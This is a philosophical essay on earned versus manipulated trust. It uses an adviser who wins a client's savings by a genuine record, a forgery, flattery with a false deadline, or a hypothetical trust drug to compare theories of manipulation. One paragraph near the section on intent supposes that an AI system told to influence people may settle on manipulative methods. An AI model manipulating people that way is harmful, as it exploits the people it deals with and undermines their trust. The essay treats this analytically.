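# Earned trust and manipulated trust: where persuasion ends and chemical or psychological interference begins

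## Trust, reliance and the ways people are brought to trust

Trust is the attitude of someone who leaves something important in another person's care without a guarantee that the person will look after it. People trust doctors with their bodies, babysitters with their children and advisers with their money, usually because they lack the time or skill to do the work themselves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* traces the danger of trust to that missing guarantee, since people who trust can lose what they handed over, and they would not need to trust if they had a guarantee.

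Most philosophical work on trust is about what trust is and when a person ought to give it. A court, a regulator or a client who has lost money often asks first how the trust came about. A good record, a forged record, flattery or (at least in principle) a drug can all produce trust, and the result may look the same to an onlooker.

Suppose that Ana has savings of $50,000 and that Ben, a financial adviser, wants to manage them. She comes to trust him and hands over the whole sum. What happened beforehand has five versions:

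- **Case A.** An independent auditor sends Ana Ben's results for the past ten years. They are good, and they are genuine.
- **Case B.** Ben gives her a ten-year record that he has forged.
- **Case C.** Ben sends gifts, praises her judgement and tells her, falsely, that the fund closes on Friday.
- **Case D.** Ben slips a drug into her coffee.
- **Case E.** Ben offers her the same drug and explains what it does, and she agrees to take it.

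The drug is hypothetical and always makes Ana trust whoever is sitting across the table. Whether its effect counts as trust is debatable, but we assume Ana feels, says and does the same things in all five versions.

In each version, Ben may be honest or dishonest. The honest Ben is good at his job and will look after the money as agreed, while the dishonest Ben intends to steal it. "Honest" here describes only his intentions for the savings, since the Ben who forges a record has lied about his past whatever he does with the money.

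### Trust and reliance

Reliance is acting on the expectation that a person or thing will behave in a certain way. When Ana moves her savings, she relies on the bank's software, the telephone line and the law of contract. Discussions of what trust adds to reliance usually start with Baier's *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), which holds that trusting someone, unlike merely relying on them, leaves a person open to betrayal. Immanuel Kant's neighbours, so the story goes, set their clocks by his regular habits. If he had slept in one morning, he would have disappointed them, but he would not have let them down or betrayed them. Baier's first approximation of trust is "accepted vulnerability to another's possible but not expected ill will".

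Reliance can outlast trust. After someone has poisoned food on a shop's shelves, customers with nowhere else to go keep buying there, but they now rely on security guards and the fear of arrest instead of people's decency. Similarly, Ana might think Ben is a crook but still deal with him because a regulator inspects his accounts every week and she can rely on his fear of prison. If he stole the money anyway, he would wrong her but not betray her, because she never trusted him. Dormandy (2020), in *An Overview of Trust and Some Key Epistemological Applications*, illustrates the difference with a stolen cake. Taking the cake is wrong in any case, but a thief who had accepted the owner's trust also betrays the owner.

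Dormandy also separates expecting *that* someone will do a thing from expecting it *of* him. When it is a woman's turn to wash the dishes but she is working late, she may expect that her partner will wash them, because he usually does. When it is his turn, she expects it of him, even if he tends to forget. If Ana trusts Ben with her savings, she expects it of him that he will look after them. Philosophers disagree about how confident she must also be that he will.

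Philosophers disagree more sharply about what Ana is counting on in Ben. Baier thinks it is his goodwill. On her account, Ana trusts Ben if she depends on his caring about her, or about what she has put in his charge, and not merely on his habits, fears or greed. Critics reply that people trust strangers without assuming that those strangers have any goodwill.

The philosopher Katherine Hawley defined trust in terms of commitment rather than motive. To trust someone is to believe that they have a commitment to do something and to rely on them to meet it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* retells her example of a man who misjudges quantities and always brings too much lunch to work. A colleague who eats the leftovers only relies on him. But if the two of them have planned tomorrow's lunch together, she can reasonably feel betrayed if he brings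 nothing.

The political theorist Russell Hardin explained trust as "encapsulated interest". On this account, Ana trusts Ben because she thinks he values their continuing relationship and so has his own reasons to take her interests into account (*Trust and Trustworthiness*, 2002, quoted by the research project InterPARES Trust). The standard objection is that this describes only a reliable person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an employer who treats the women on his staff well because he wants to keep them near him for his sexual daydreams. He values the relationship and serves most of their interests, but they would not call him trustworthy if they knew why.

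The honest Ben who drugs Ana's coffee and then invests her money faithfully fits these accounts differently. On Hawley's account, he has a commitment and keeps it. On Hardin's, he may only want to keep a client. On Baier's, he is hard to place, because drugging Ana is difficult to reconcile with goodwill toward her, even if he invests her money well. It seems best to call a person trustworthy if he is competent and committed in the matter he is trusted with, whatever his motive. Trust is usually limited to particular matters. Baier treats it as a relation between one person, another, and something the first leaves in the second's care. Ben can therefore be trustworthy with Ana's savings even though she can't trust him not to drug her.

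Trust need not be mutual. Cogley's *Trust and the Trickster Problem* discusses Bernie Madoff, the New York financier whose investment business was a fraud. Suppose Madoff tells a prospective client that a deal will collapse without her money, counting on his need to move her. He is relying on her goodwill, which on some accounts means that he trusts her. But if she refuses, he has no grounds to feel betrayed, and he will probably just look for someone else. Cogley concludes that trusting someone involves believing you are entitled to their goodwill. A swindler has no such entitlement, so Madoff only relied on his clients, although they trusted him.

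All these accounts describe what Ana's attitude is about, but they largely leave out how she came to have it. Baier does add, in a parenthesis, that proper trust would survive both parties' awareness of it. A forged record can convince Ana that Ben has a commitment and will meet it, just as a genuine one can. By Baier's test, too, the dishonest Ben betrays her in case B as fully as in case A. Separating trust from reliance therefore does not explain how honestly won trust differs from trust won dishonestly.

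### Deserved trust and earned trust

Ana's trust in Ben is deserved if he is in fact competent and committed with other people's savings, however she came to trust him. It is earned if she came to trust him through honest means that gave her real evidence or reasons. Deserved and earned trust are easy to confuse, but her trust can be either one without the other.

| | Ben is trustworthy with the savings | Ben is not trustworthy with the savings |
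|---|---|---|
| **Ana's trust is earned** | Genuine record; Ben is able and means to look after the money (A) | Genuine record; the ten good years were luck, or Ben now plans a theft (A) |
| **Ana's trust is not earned** | Forged record, flattery or a drug; Ben invests the money well (B, C, D, E) | Forged record, flattery or a drug; Ben takes the money (B, C, D, E) |

An adviser can manipulate a client even if he would serve her well. Suppose Ben is a gifted new investment adviser with no track record. He knows that clients avoid beginners, and he correctly believes that he would serve Ana better than her present adviser does, so he forges ten years of results. Ana has no complaint about her returns, but she does have one about the forgery, because Ben used a trick to determine what she would believe about him. She was also lucky, since a thief could have shown her the same document.

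Evidence given honestly can also mislead. Of 1,024 advisers who each had an even chance of beating the market in any given year, one on average would beat it ten years running by luck alone. If Ben is that adviser, the auditor's figures are accurate and Ben sincerely believes in his skill, but he has none. Ana's trust is then earned but undeserved, and nobody has deceived her. The version in which Ben plans a theft is less clear-cut. The auditor has still dealt honestly with Ana, but Ben is hiding something, and if he had used the genuine record himself to lure her, one could fairly say he deceived her with true documents.

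Philosophers draw similar but slightly different distinctions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls trust "well-grounded" when its target is trustworthy, which matches deserved trust, and "justified" when it is rational, for instance because it rests on good evidence. Justified trust is close to earned trust, but a forged record can make trust justified without making it earned. If the forgery would fool a careful reader, Ana is as reasonable in case B as in case A. Asking only whether she was sensible would therefore miss Ben's cheating, though someone who started from the cheating might wrongly blame her for carelessness.

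The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an account that compares trusting to archery. Trust succeeds when the trusted person does what they were trusted to do, as a shot succeeds when it hits the target. Trust is competent when it comes from a reliable ability to trust the right people. Either can occur without the other. In the best case, trust succeeds *because of* that ability, which requires more than success and competence occurring together. The gifted forger case fits this account fairly well, since Ana reads financial records skilfully and her money is safe, but her skill is not the reason it is safe.

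The bottom row of the table also includes trust that isn't produced by manipulation or direct interference with the mind, and so isn't manipulated trust. A small child trusts its mother without having weighed any evidence. Parents sometimes lend a teenager the car even though they half expect it to be damaged, because they hope that being trusted will make the teenager more responsible. Philosophers call this therapeutic trust. Neither the mother nor the teenager has earned the trust in the sense above, and neither has manipulated anyone. The drug that Ana agrees to take is harder to classify. It gives her no evidence about Ben, so it cannot earn him her trust, but she knew what she was taking, and how much that excuses depends on exactly what she agreed to.

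### Persuasion, manipulation, coercion and neurointervention

Four kinds of influence recur in these disputes. *Persuasion*, in the narrow sense, offers reasons that the other person can weigh and reject, though some writers use the word for any successful attempt to change someone's mind. *Coercion* uses threats that leave the target no acceptable alternative. *Manipulation* works against the target's ability to respond to reasons and is distinct from both honest persuasion and coercion, though philosophers dispute the exact definition. A *neurointervention* changes mental states by physically altering the brain, for instance with a drug.

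The auditor's letter is persuasion, the drug is a neurointervention, and Ben's gifts, praise and invented deadline are everyday manipulation. Ben's tactics resemble those in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), where Irving tries to change a woman's plans after his reasons have failed to persuade her. He can charm her, exaggerate the advantages of what he wants, or play on a fear. He can also target trust directly by making her doubt her own judgement so that she will rely on his. Madoff's methods were more pleasant. According to a press account that Cogley quotes, he entertained clients on a 55-foot fishing boat and used his support for charities to widen his circle of trust. His hospitality was weak evidence at best that his bookkeeping was honest.

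Forgery is also a form of manipulation, but it works differently from charm. In case B, Ben gives Ana false figures but does not interfere with her reasoning, so she draws the conclusion that would have been right if the figures were true.

The drug in Ana's coffee doesn't fit neatly into the existing vocabulary. In debates about free will, "manipulation" often means reprogramming most or all of a person's mental states, for example by direct neurological engineering. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this "global manipulation" to distinguish it from ordinary manipulation. Ben's drug acts directly on the brain, as global manipulation can, but its purpose is ordinary, since it changes only Ana's attitude towards one man.

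The five cases do not include coercion because it can make someone invest without making her trust the person she invests with. If Ben threatens to publish Ana's private letters unless she invests, she may well pay, but she will trust him less than before. Simpson (2023), in *The Value of Trust*, groups threats with deceit and manipulation as ways of making other people reliable without trusting them. The three look alike from Ben's side, but Ana can hardly fail to notice a threat, while deceit and manipulation can leave her trusting him.

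### What a score or a sum of money can show

Social scientists commonly measure trust by asking people about it or by watching what they do with money. The standard survey question, which Simpson says researchers have used for decades and across the world, asks whether most people can be trusted or whether one needs to be very careful in dealing with them. People who score high report better health and more happiness, and societies that score high tend to have more growth and less corruption. But the question is deliberately general. It omits who the other person is, how well one knows him and what is at stake, so it can't measure Ana's trust in Ben. Asking her to rate Ben from one to ten would fix that, but it still wouldn't distinguish earned trust from manipulated trust. Ana gives him a nine in all five cases, and a successful forgery gets the same rating from her as a genuine record would.

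Handing over money is also an imperfect measure of trust because people can do it for other reasons. *Being Pragmatic about Trust* (Nickel, 2017) describes a version of the "trust game", the usual laboratory measure. Francesca can give George $20, which he will turn into $80, and he alone decides whether to return any of it. Explanations of cooperation built on the game treat her willingness to pay as trust, whatever her reason. She might pay because she thinks George sees her as an enemy and likes to keep his enemies close. Most philosophers would say that in this case she has made a shrewd bet but does not trust George.

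Nickel defends the broad usage on the grounds that the finer points of motive seem to make no difference when the aim is to explain how cooperation starts between parties who share no rules or institutions. His example is the French explorer La Salle landing with armed men at an Illinois settlement in North America, where the two sides offered peace pipes and then ate together. If trust required optimism about the other side's goodwill, it could not help explain anything that grew from that meeting. This is a fair argument about social explanation, but it does not carry over to judging Ben, which requires knowing the reasons behind the payment.

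Cogley distinguishes entrusting, an act people do for many reasons, from trusting, an attitude that fewer reasons support. A wife whose husband has been unfaithful may stop checking up on him because she believes his promises, or because the checking wears her out and she has children to look after. In the second case she entrusts the marriage to him without trusting him. Ana's $50,000 could likewise come from trust, from a gamble by someone with no better option, or from fear of what Ben will do with her letters.

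Even when Ana certainly paid because she trusted Ben, the amount does not show what her trust depended on, which differs across the five cases. In case A, if Ben had managed money badly, the record would probably have been worse and Ana would have kept her savings. Forgery makes the record independent of Ben's conduct, though Ana still reads records as carefully as ever. Flattery and a false deadline make her worse at using what she knows about him. The drug would have worked just as well if she had been dealing with a bankrupt, whether or not she agreed to take it. To find any of this out, a judge would have to ask Ana what she would have done if the figures had been poor, trace where Ben got the document, or order a blood test.

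## Choosing a test for manipulation

A judge can trace the document or test Ana's blood to find out what Ben did to win her trust, but must then decide whether it was manipulation. The quickest test would be to count any influence that is neither rational persuasion nor coercion as manipulation, but this has a consequence few would accept. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that anyone who accepts this definition and also thinks manipulation is always wrong must conclude that rational persuasion is the only legitimate way to influence people.

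Philosophers have therefore looked for a feature whose presence identifies manipulation. Robert Noggle, who wrote the encyclopedia's entry, defends his own theory, so he is not a neutral critic of the other theories the entry criticizes.

Manipulation that changes a person's situation without changing their mind matters little here. *Manipulation in Politics* (Noggle, 2021) retells a story by the philosopher Joel Rudinow about a man called Smith who wants a bed in a psychiatric clinic. The admitting officer refuses, so Smith climbs a water tower, and the police talk him down and bring him back to the clinic, which now has to take him. Smith fooled the police but not the officer, whom he had told exactly what he was going to do. Ben could similarly make Ana rely on him by buying every other advisory firm in town, but to win her trust he has to influence her mind.

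### Bypassing reason

Suppose subliminal advertising worked as people commonly imagine, and a message too brief to notice made viewers buy a Coke without thinking. That would plainly be manipulation, and it suggests a test: an influence is manipulative if it produces behaviour without any input from the target's deliberation. Hypnosis and conditioning also meet this test, at least as popular accounts portray them.

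Real subliminal messages are almost certainly much weaker than that, and everyday manipulators don't use anything like them. In the encyclopedia's example, Irving wants to change Tonya's plans, and none of the tactics he might try stops her from deliberating. Ana also deliberates in cases B and C, since she reads the forged figures carefully and thinks about the Friday deadline. Only the drug, among Ben's methods, would count as manipulation under this test.

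A looser version seems too broad, because it covers any influence that works by something other than reasons, even if the target also deliberates. The philosopher Joseph Raz wrote in this spirit that manipulation "perverts the way that person reaches decisions". But job applicants wear suits to interviews because suits make a good impression, even though an interviewer can infer almost nothing from one day's suit about what the applicant is like on other days. It would be odd to call that manipulation, or to say the same of a gruesome film about texting while driving that contains no new information, or of asking a bully to imagine being bullied.

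Defenders of the looser version can reply that "manipulation" is a neutral word and that the suit is a harmless instance. They must then explain what makes other instances harmful, which is what the judge wanted to know. They can also widen "reason" to include appeals to emotion, but then they must say which emotional appeals are manipulative, so they still need a test for manipulation.

In the workshop draft *You're Too Smart to Be Manipulated By This Paper*, Barnhill gives two cases that count against any test based on the psychological mechanism alone. A homeowner bakes cookies before an open house so that the smell will make buyers keener. A baker puts fresh cookies in an open window so that the smell will bring people in from the street. Barnhill judges only the first to be manipulation, although both work through the same smell. One natural explanation is that a good smell is a reason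 to buy cookies but not to buy a house.

In *Defining Manipulation* (2025), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein describes manipulation more broadly, as influence that does not respect the victim's capacity for reflective and deliberative choice. This covers many cases, though Sunstein grants that no single definition covers them all. A judge who adopts it still has to decide whether the homeowner's use of cookies respects that capacity.

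### Hidden influence

In 2019 Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum proposed that manipulation is hidden influence, which people are not aware of and could not easily become aware of. Ben's forgery and the drug in Ana's coffee both work only while she does not know about them. The proposal also explains why manipulation seems opposed to reason, since people can't scrutinise an influence they haven't noticed. It would also be convenient for a judge, because it depends largely on what Ana knew at the time.

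Nagging is the obvious difficulty for a test that requires manipulation to be hidden. A teenager who asks for a new phone every evening for a month is hiding nothing. Guilt trips are often just as open. In one of Barnhill's cases, Janice has booked a holiday in Brazil, and her father Mike, who thinks she should save her money, spends a weekend telling her that her parents will be "sick with fear". She feels guilty and cancels, even though she may know exactly what Mike is doing and how.

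*Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation* (Werner, 2024) reports a reply from Susser and his co-authors that open influence of this kind is either persuasion, perhaps by bad reasons, or coercion. This reply has some force for the guilt trip, because a parent's distress is a reason of sorts. It is much less convincing for nagging, because the twentieth request adds no reason to the first and the parents can still refuse.

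Another reply is that manipulators conceal their intentions, though not necessarily their influence. Radim Belohrad holds that they always project intentions that differ from their real ones. This view helps in Ana's case, because if the dishonest Ben uses his genuine record to lure her, every figure is true but he is pretending to want to look after her money. The view does not help with the teenager, whose intention is obvious. Gregory Whitfield requires only that manipulators be able to plausibly deny their intentions, but nagging seems to work, and to count as manipulation, even if the teenager could not do so.

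Barnhill concludes that manipulators often hide what they are doing, but that hiding it isn't what makes them manipulators. That seems right. Concealment would be good evidence that Ben was manipulating, but he could still have been manipulating if he acted openly.

### Trickery

In *Manipulative Actions*, Noggle (1996) compares manipulation to operating levers in someone's mind. The levers are belief, desire and emotion, and each has ideals. A belief should be true, and a person should attend to it only if it bears on the matter at hand. Desires should follow what the person believes she has most reason to do. An emotion should be appropriate and should draw attention to what is most important. Acting manipulatively means trying to move someone's beliefs, desires or emotions away from these ideals.

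Iago, the villain of Shakespeare's *Othello*, fits this description. He convinces Othello that his wife has been unfaithful, partly by getting him to read a great deal into a misplaced handkerchief, and inflames his jealousy until he kills her. The account also covers milder tactics. Suppose Hansel and Gretel have agreed to take turns choosing where to eat. It is Gretel's turn, but Hansel sulks because he wants Chinese food. He is trying to make his preference weigh more with her than it should, and he doesn't need to change any of her beliefs to do so, since she already knows what he wants. Ben's gifts and praise work similarly, by keeping Ana's mind on how pleasant he is when she should be thinking about his results.

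People disagree about which emotions are appropriate and which facts are relevant, so Noggle's account has to specify whose ideals count. He chose the manipulator's own. Lying works the same way, since a liar asserts what *he* believes to be false, even if it turns out to be true. Also, a rule against manipulation makes little sense unless people can tell when they are breaking it.

The same technique can therefore be innocent or manipulative, depending on where the person using it means to lead the listener. Someone who describes starving children vividly so that a listener will give their suffering its proper weight is doing what Noggle calls "non-rational counselling", not manipulating the listener. The interview suit is no longer a problem either, because an applicant who really is tidy and dresses to show it is not misleading anyone.

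The drawback is that sincere people cannot manipulate, however bad their ideals. Noggle accepts that a racist who stirs up racial fears he considers reasonable is not manipulating anyone, but adds that such a person may be worse than a manipulator. Werner gives a more extreme example, an egoist called Egon who thinks the ideal state for everyone else is whatever serves him best. Egon lies, flatters and frightens people as it suits him, but he never manipulates anyone by this standard because he never moves them away from what he considers ideal for them.

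Ana's case raises a similar problem. The honest Ben believes she would be right to trust him. If he drugs her coffee, he moves her attitude towards what he takes to be its ideal, so by the 1996 standard he may not be manipulating her. Noggle could answer that trust should also rest on evidence, and that Ben knows hers does not. But Noggle would then need an ideal for how people form their attitudes, in addition to the ideals of truth, relevance and fit.

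The alternative is to ask whether the belief or emotion really is faulty, which is the objective standard the philosopher Jason Hanna uses. By this standard, Egon is a manipulator. But so, perhaps, is the sincere adviser whose ten good years were luck, since his accurate figures give Ana a false belief in his skill. Treating him like a forger seems unfair. An objective standard is therefore better for judging whether Ana was mistaken than for judging whether Ben wronged her.

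Barnhill accepts the core of Noggle's account but thinks it too broad. In her fictional cases about President George W. Bush, Vice President Dick Cheney flatters him as a man with the courage to make tough decisions, while the political adviser Karl Rove tells him that looking tough will get him re-elected. Both lead Bush to approve torture by appealing to something other than the merits of the policy, but only Cheney seems to manipulate him, since Rove simply appeals to his self-interest. Barnhill therefore adds that the target must fall short of the ideals in ways that are *typically* against the target's own interests, or likely to be against them in the present context. The word "typically" lets the definition cover a nurse who flirts with a stubborn patient until he takes his heart medicine, because yielding to flirtation isn't usually a good way to look after oneself, even though he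 benefits in this case.

Nagging remains a difficulty even after these repairs, because the parents who finally buy the phone may just be tired, without having any false beliefs or inappropriate emotions.

### Pressure short of coercion

In their 1986 history of informed consent, Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King discussed a patient who is not convinced that he needs a drug but takes it to stay on good terms with his doctor, who has made it clear that she will be upset if he refuses. She has not persuaded him, but she has not coerced him either, because refusing would be awkward and difficult but not overwhelmingly so. They classed such in-between cases as manipulation. On this approach, manipulation is pressure that stops short of coercion, so nagging, sulking and peer pressure are central examples.

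Ben's forgery is a clear case of manipulation, but it puts Ana under no pressure, so manipulation doesn't require pressure. Most writers who discuss manipulative pressure accept this and claim only that pressure is one form of manipulation.

Pressure alone may not be enough for manipulation either. If Ana tells Ben that she will take her savings elsewhere unless he halves his fee, she presses him hard, but she is only bargaining. Rudinow argued that pressure is manipulative when it plays on a supposed weakness that will make the target unable to resist. This test would exclude Ana's bargaining but still cover a salesman who presses her because he has noticed that she can't bear to seem rude.

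Rudinow defined manipulation as either deception or playing on a weakness. This covers nearly every case but doesn't explain why two such different things share a name. Patricia Greenspan has suggested that manipulation is partly deception and partly coercion. Ben's false deadline fits this description, since it is a lie that hurries Ana. But a forged record on its own involves no pressure, and a gang of teenagers can press a friend to smoke without deceiving him.

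Pressure is the least useful of these tests for judging trust. Nagging, like coercion, may get Ana's signature without winning her trust. Pressure matters mainly when it stops her from checking, as the deadline does.

### Carelessness about reasons

Michael Klenk's *(Online) manipulation* (2022) starts from the observation that manipulation is sometimes overt and defines it as careless influence. Manipulators want someone to do, think or feel something, and they do not care whether their method reveals any reasons for it. A teenager asking his parents for a phone for the twentieth time, for example, cares whether the request works, not whether it gives them a reason to buy the phone.

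Because the definition concerns the manipulator's attitude, it covers both trickery and pressure. It also covers Egon, who chooses between argument and intimidation purely by their results. It covers the honest Ben who drugs Ana, even if he deserves her trust, because the drug gives her no evidence of whether he does.

Iago plans everything, but he is "careless" in Klenk's sense because he is indifferent to whether his hints give Othello any real reason for jealousy. A serious worry is that the definition is too broad. Plenty of applicants wear a suit to an interview because suits work, without considering whether it gives the interviewer a reason to hire them. A defender could say that the suit does provide a little information, such as that the applicant takes the interview seriously, or could accept that wearing it is a trivial form of manipulation. Either way, a judge would need to ask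 how much the person ought to have cared, and an investment adviser should care much more than an applicant choosing clothes.

### Three recent proposals

In his 2025 book, Noggle replaces his earlier account with what he calls the Mistake Account, which defines manipulation as influence that works by inducing a mistake. The definition is meant to cover both trickery and pressure. Someone who falls for a trick adopts a faulty belief, emotion or other mental state, while someone who yields to pressure acts against their own better judgement, a mistake philosophers call akrasia. According to the publisher's description, Noggle draws on people's tendency to choose a lesser good over a greater one when the lesser is immediately available. The nagged parents, for example, think the phone is a bad idea, but buying it will bring them peace tonight.

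The claim about akrasia is the weak point, and the philosopher Shlomo Cohen has challenged it. The patient whose doctor will be upset may sensibly judge that keeping her goodwill is worth a course of tablets. If so, he has not acted against his better judgement and has made no obvious mistake. Noggle would have to find a mistake or deny that the doctor manipulated him.

A judge who uses this test must also avoid treating every foolish choice as a sign of manipulation. Ana might have chosen Ben because she liked his tie, which would have been her own mistake. When the economists George Akerlof and Robert Shiller described a range of sales practices as manipulative, the critic Sarah Skwire replied that they were showing contempt for the decisions of people poorer than themselves. Dowding and Oprea similarly complain that many philosophical accounts ignore how far real people fall short of the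 rational ideal.

Massimo Renzo, also writing in 2025, argues that manipulators need their target's ability to reason and do not bypass her agency. On his view, they intentionally interfere with her efforts to respond to her reasons, so that she either fails to do what she has reason to do or does it for the wrong reason. This lets them use her own agency for someone else's ends.

Of all the accounts, this one best describes the gifted beginner who forges his record. Ana has good reason to hire him, but she hires him because of ten years of results that never happened. He also depends on her reading those results intelligently. The drug fits less well, because it makes her ability to judge advisers irrelevant rather than exploiting it, although Ben does need her to act on her new trust when she signs the transfer.

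The encyclopedia's objection to accounts of this type is that "reasons" can mean several things. The reasons Ana fails to respond to might be the ones she actually has or the ones she would have if her beliefs were true, and they might be moral or prudential. Noggle thinks his theory could also be put in terms of reasons, in which case he would face the same question.

Cohen's 2025 book gives up the search for a definition. He treats manipulation as a cluster concept, like a family whose members resemble one another without all sharing any single feature. What holds the cluster together is a metaphor, that of operating a person as if she were a mechanism. How well the metaphor fits depends on six features, several of which come in degrees:

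- the influencer intends to influence the target in this mechanical way
- he gets inside the target's head
- he exploits her psychological vulnerabilities
- the influence is not transparent
- it has effects she does not want
- it departs from what people would expect in the situation

No set of these conditions is both necessary and sufficient for manipulation, and Cohen thinks there is no sharp boundary between manipulation and other influence. Felicia Ackerman suggested something similar in 1995. Barnhill found the idea tempting and joked that she would fall back on it once her audience raised seventeen counterexamples to her own definition.

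A concept can still be useful without a precise definition. In *Online manipulation*, Jongepier and Klenk (2022) borrow a comparison with mountains, which geologists study and climbers climb although nobody can state necessary and sufficient conditions for being one. But they also note that if manipulative acts have no element in common, no single moral reason can count against all of them. Doing without a precise definition is also awkward for a court that has to give a yes or no answer, though Sunstein, who proposes a legal right against some forms of manipulation, thinks an approximate definition is enough for that purpose.

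### Whether manipulation needs intent

The philosopher Marcia Baron observes that it would be strange to apologise for manipulating a friend and add that you didn't mean to and hadn't realised you were doing it. Jongepier and Klenk take such cases to support a general requirement that a manipulator must be able to form intentions and act on them. Noggle's 1996 account has a stricter requirement, that the manipulator must have a particular intention, because it defines manipulation as an attempt to lead someone astray.

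Proving that intention would be very hard. If Smith made Jones angry, deciding whether Smith acted manipulatively would require knowing how angry he thought Jones ought to be, how angry he thought Jones already was, and what effect he expected his words to have. Noggle himself concluded that manipulation is a poor candidate for blame and punishment, and that it is better to encourage people to examine their own motives.

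Baron's requirement is weaker. A manipulator must aim to get the other person to do what he wants, but he need only be reckless about how he does it, and he need not be aware of his aim. Kate Manne goes further with the example of Joan, who sends extravagant presents to relatives who she thinks neglect her. The presents make them feel guilty, and in Manne's telling this seems to be their point, although Joan doesn't consciously intend it. Someone who wants a stricter requirement can deny that Joan is manipulative, but a strict requirement would also rule out manipulation by small children, who seem able to manipulate their parents long before they can form complicated plans about other people's minds.

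Baron's standard is more practical for a judge. Ben may sincerely believe that the gifts were good manners and that the fund more or less closed on Friday, but his conduct still counts as manipulation under this standard because he wanted the account and did not much care how he got it.

The question is harder when a machine chooses the method of influence. A company's algorithm might try out variations of a website, keep whichever ones sell most, and settle on designs that everyone would call manipulative if a person had chosen them. An artificial intelligence told to influence people may well find such methods too. Some philosophers say that manipulation needs no intention, or that machines manipulate only in a looser sense. Another option is to extend Klenk's idea of carelessness from the influence to the making of the machine, and hold the designers responsible if they did not take enough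 care to prevent manipulation.

### When manipulation is wrong, and why

Most philosophers avoid defining manipulation as wrongful influence, whereas murder is defined as wrongful homicide. Allen Wood argues that the word should refer to facts that can be reasons for condemning something. If manipulation were wrong by definition, telling Ana that Ben had manipulated her would do little to explain what he did wrong.

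Hardly anyone thinks manipulation is wrong whatever the consequences. If an interrogator could manipulate a captured terrorist into revealing where she has hidden a bomb, most people would want him to do it. Philosophers disagree about whether there is still a moral reason against manipulation in such cases. If manipulation is *pro tanto* wrong, there is always a moral reason against it, though other reasons can outweigh it, so the interrogator should prefer an honest method that would work equally well. If it is only *prima facie* wrong, the presumption against it can disappear altogether, and he would then have no moral reason against manipulating her.

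Parmer states the difference in *Manipulation in Work and Play*: "Exceptions outweigh, while exemptions undercut." A feint in a ball game is an exemption, because nobody thinks the player did something regrettable that winning justified. Baron combines the two views. She thinks manipulation is presumptively wrong, that the presumption sometimes lapses, and that where it holds, stronger reasons can still outweigh the wrong.

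Cohen, in *How to Think about the Basic Moral Status of Manipulation*, denies that manipulation is even presumptively wrong. He argues that no wrong-making feature, whether deception, exploitation or disrespect for autonomy, is present in every case, and that manipulation is an indispensable "social lubricant". People use non-rational means to calm a nervous guest or get past an awkward moment, and life would be worse if they stopped. His argument is persuasive about the nervous guest, but it depends on a broad concept that includes many things people don't ordinarily call manipulation. Even if we accept that concept, the argument doesn't help Ben, since few clients would think a forged record serves the same purpose.

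Harm does not fully explain why manipulation is wrong when it is. The gifted beginner made Ana richer but still wronged her. Loss of autonomy is a more popular explanation, but Sarah Buss objects that manipulators usually leave their targets to make their own choices. Manipulation can even support autonomy, as when Irving manipulates Tonya into keeping her own resolution to leave an abusive partner. An honest method would still have been better, and her autonomy alone does not easily explain why.

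A third explanation comes from Immanuel Kant's principle that people should not treat one another as mere things. Claudia Mills writes that a manipulator treats reasons "not as logical justifiers but as causal levers", so a bad reason works as well for the manipulator as a good one. Sunstein's *Evaluating Manipulation* (2025) combines this kind of objection with one about welfare, since manipulators displace the choices of the people whose lives are at stake.

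Sophie Gibert argued in 2023 that all these explanations misidentify what makes manipulation wrong. She thinks it is wrong only when it infringes some other right, and that the infringement is all that makes it wrong. Her view accounts well for Ben's worst methods. Drugging Ana infringes her right over her own body, and if the dishonest Ben takes her savings, he infringes her right to her property. The forgery infringes whatever right she has not to be deceived. It is harder to say which right he infringes by praising her judgement until she stops checking his. Defenders of Gibert's view must either name a right they have independent reason to accept, such as the right against mental interference that Thomas Douglas has proposed, or conclude that calculated flattery does not wrong Ana.

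Greenspan's suggestion seems more helpful here. She holds that when manipulation is wrong, it violates the terms of the relationship between the two people. Those terms vary, so bluffing is allowed between card players but not between an adviser and his client. Noggle similarly argued in 1996 that people must renounce manipulation to have any relationship based on mutual trust. If so, someone who manipulates another person into trusting him breaks the terms of the relationship he is trying to create.

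### The tests applied to Ben

The table assumes that Ben is honest in case A. Where his intentions matter to the other answers, it says so.

| Test | A: genuine record | B: forged record | C: gifts, praise, false deadline | D: secret drug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bypasses reason | No | No | No | Yes |
| Hidden influence | No | Yes | The false deadline, perhaps the praise | Yes |
| Trickery, by Ben's own ideals | No | Yes | Yes | Yes if he is dishonest; doubtful if he is honest |
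| Pressure short of coercion | No | No | Yes | No |
| Carelessness about reasons | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Induces a mistake (Noggle 2025) | No | Yes | Yes | Only if trusting without evidence is a mistake |
| Turns her agency against her (Renzo) | No | Yes | Yes | Doubtful |
| Cluster of features (Cohen) | No | Yes | More or less, depending on degree | Yes |

The best general test of whether Ben won Ana's trust honestly is whether he was careless about reasons. This test gives the expected answer in all four cases, whatever Ben means to do with the money, and it doesn't require proof that he set out to mislead her. The test is too broad, but that matters little between an adviser and a client, because the client is entitled to expect reasons.

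Other purposes call for other tests. Someone judging how much to blame Ben should look at Ben's own ideals and intentions, as Noggle did in 1996. An investigator sorting many complaints could first check for hidden influence, which is comparatively easy, provided she does not dismiss cases where everything happened in the open. Pressure matters most when the dispute is about Ana's signature rather than her trust. Cohen's features are useful for comparing how manipulative two sales campaigns were, when nobody needs a yes-or-no answer.

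A definition of trust needs a separate condition to rule out drugging. Several of the tests don't clearly count drugging as manipulation, and Renzo's explanation is that it may instead be a more direct kind of interference. A definition that excluded only trust won by manipulation could therefore include the trust Ben produced by drugging Ana's coffee.

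## Checking whether the signs of trustworthiness are genuine

Ben's forgery counts as manipulation under nearly every test, but none of these tests helps Ana when the letter arrives, because she doesn't know he forged it. She can't observe his honesty directly either, so she must decide what she can infer about him from ten years of figures on headed paper.

The economist Michael Bacharach and the sociologist Diego Gambetta built a theory of trust around this difficulty in *Trust in Signs* (2001). The properties that make people trustworthy, such as honesty or a long-term interest in the relationship, are invisible, so others infer them from observable signs such as a signature, an accent or a steady look. In one of their examples, a traveller in a departure lounge leaves his bag with a stranger because her tweed jacket and shooting stick suggest the sort of person who will look after it.

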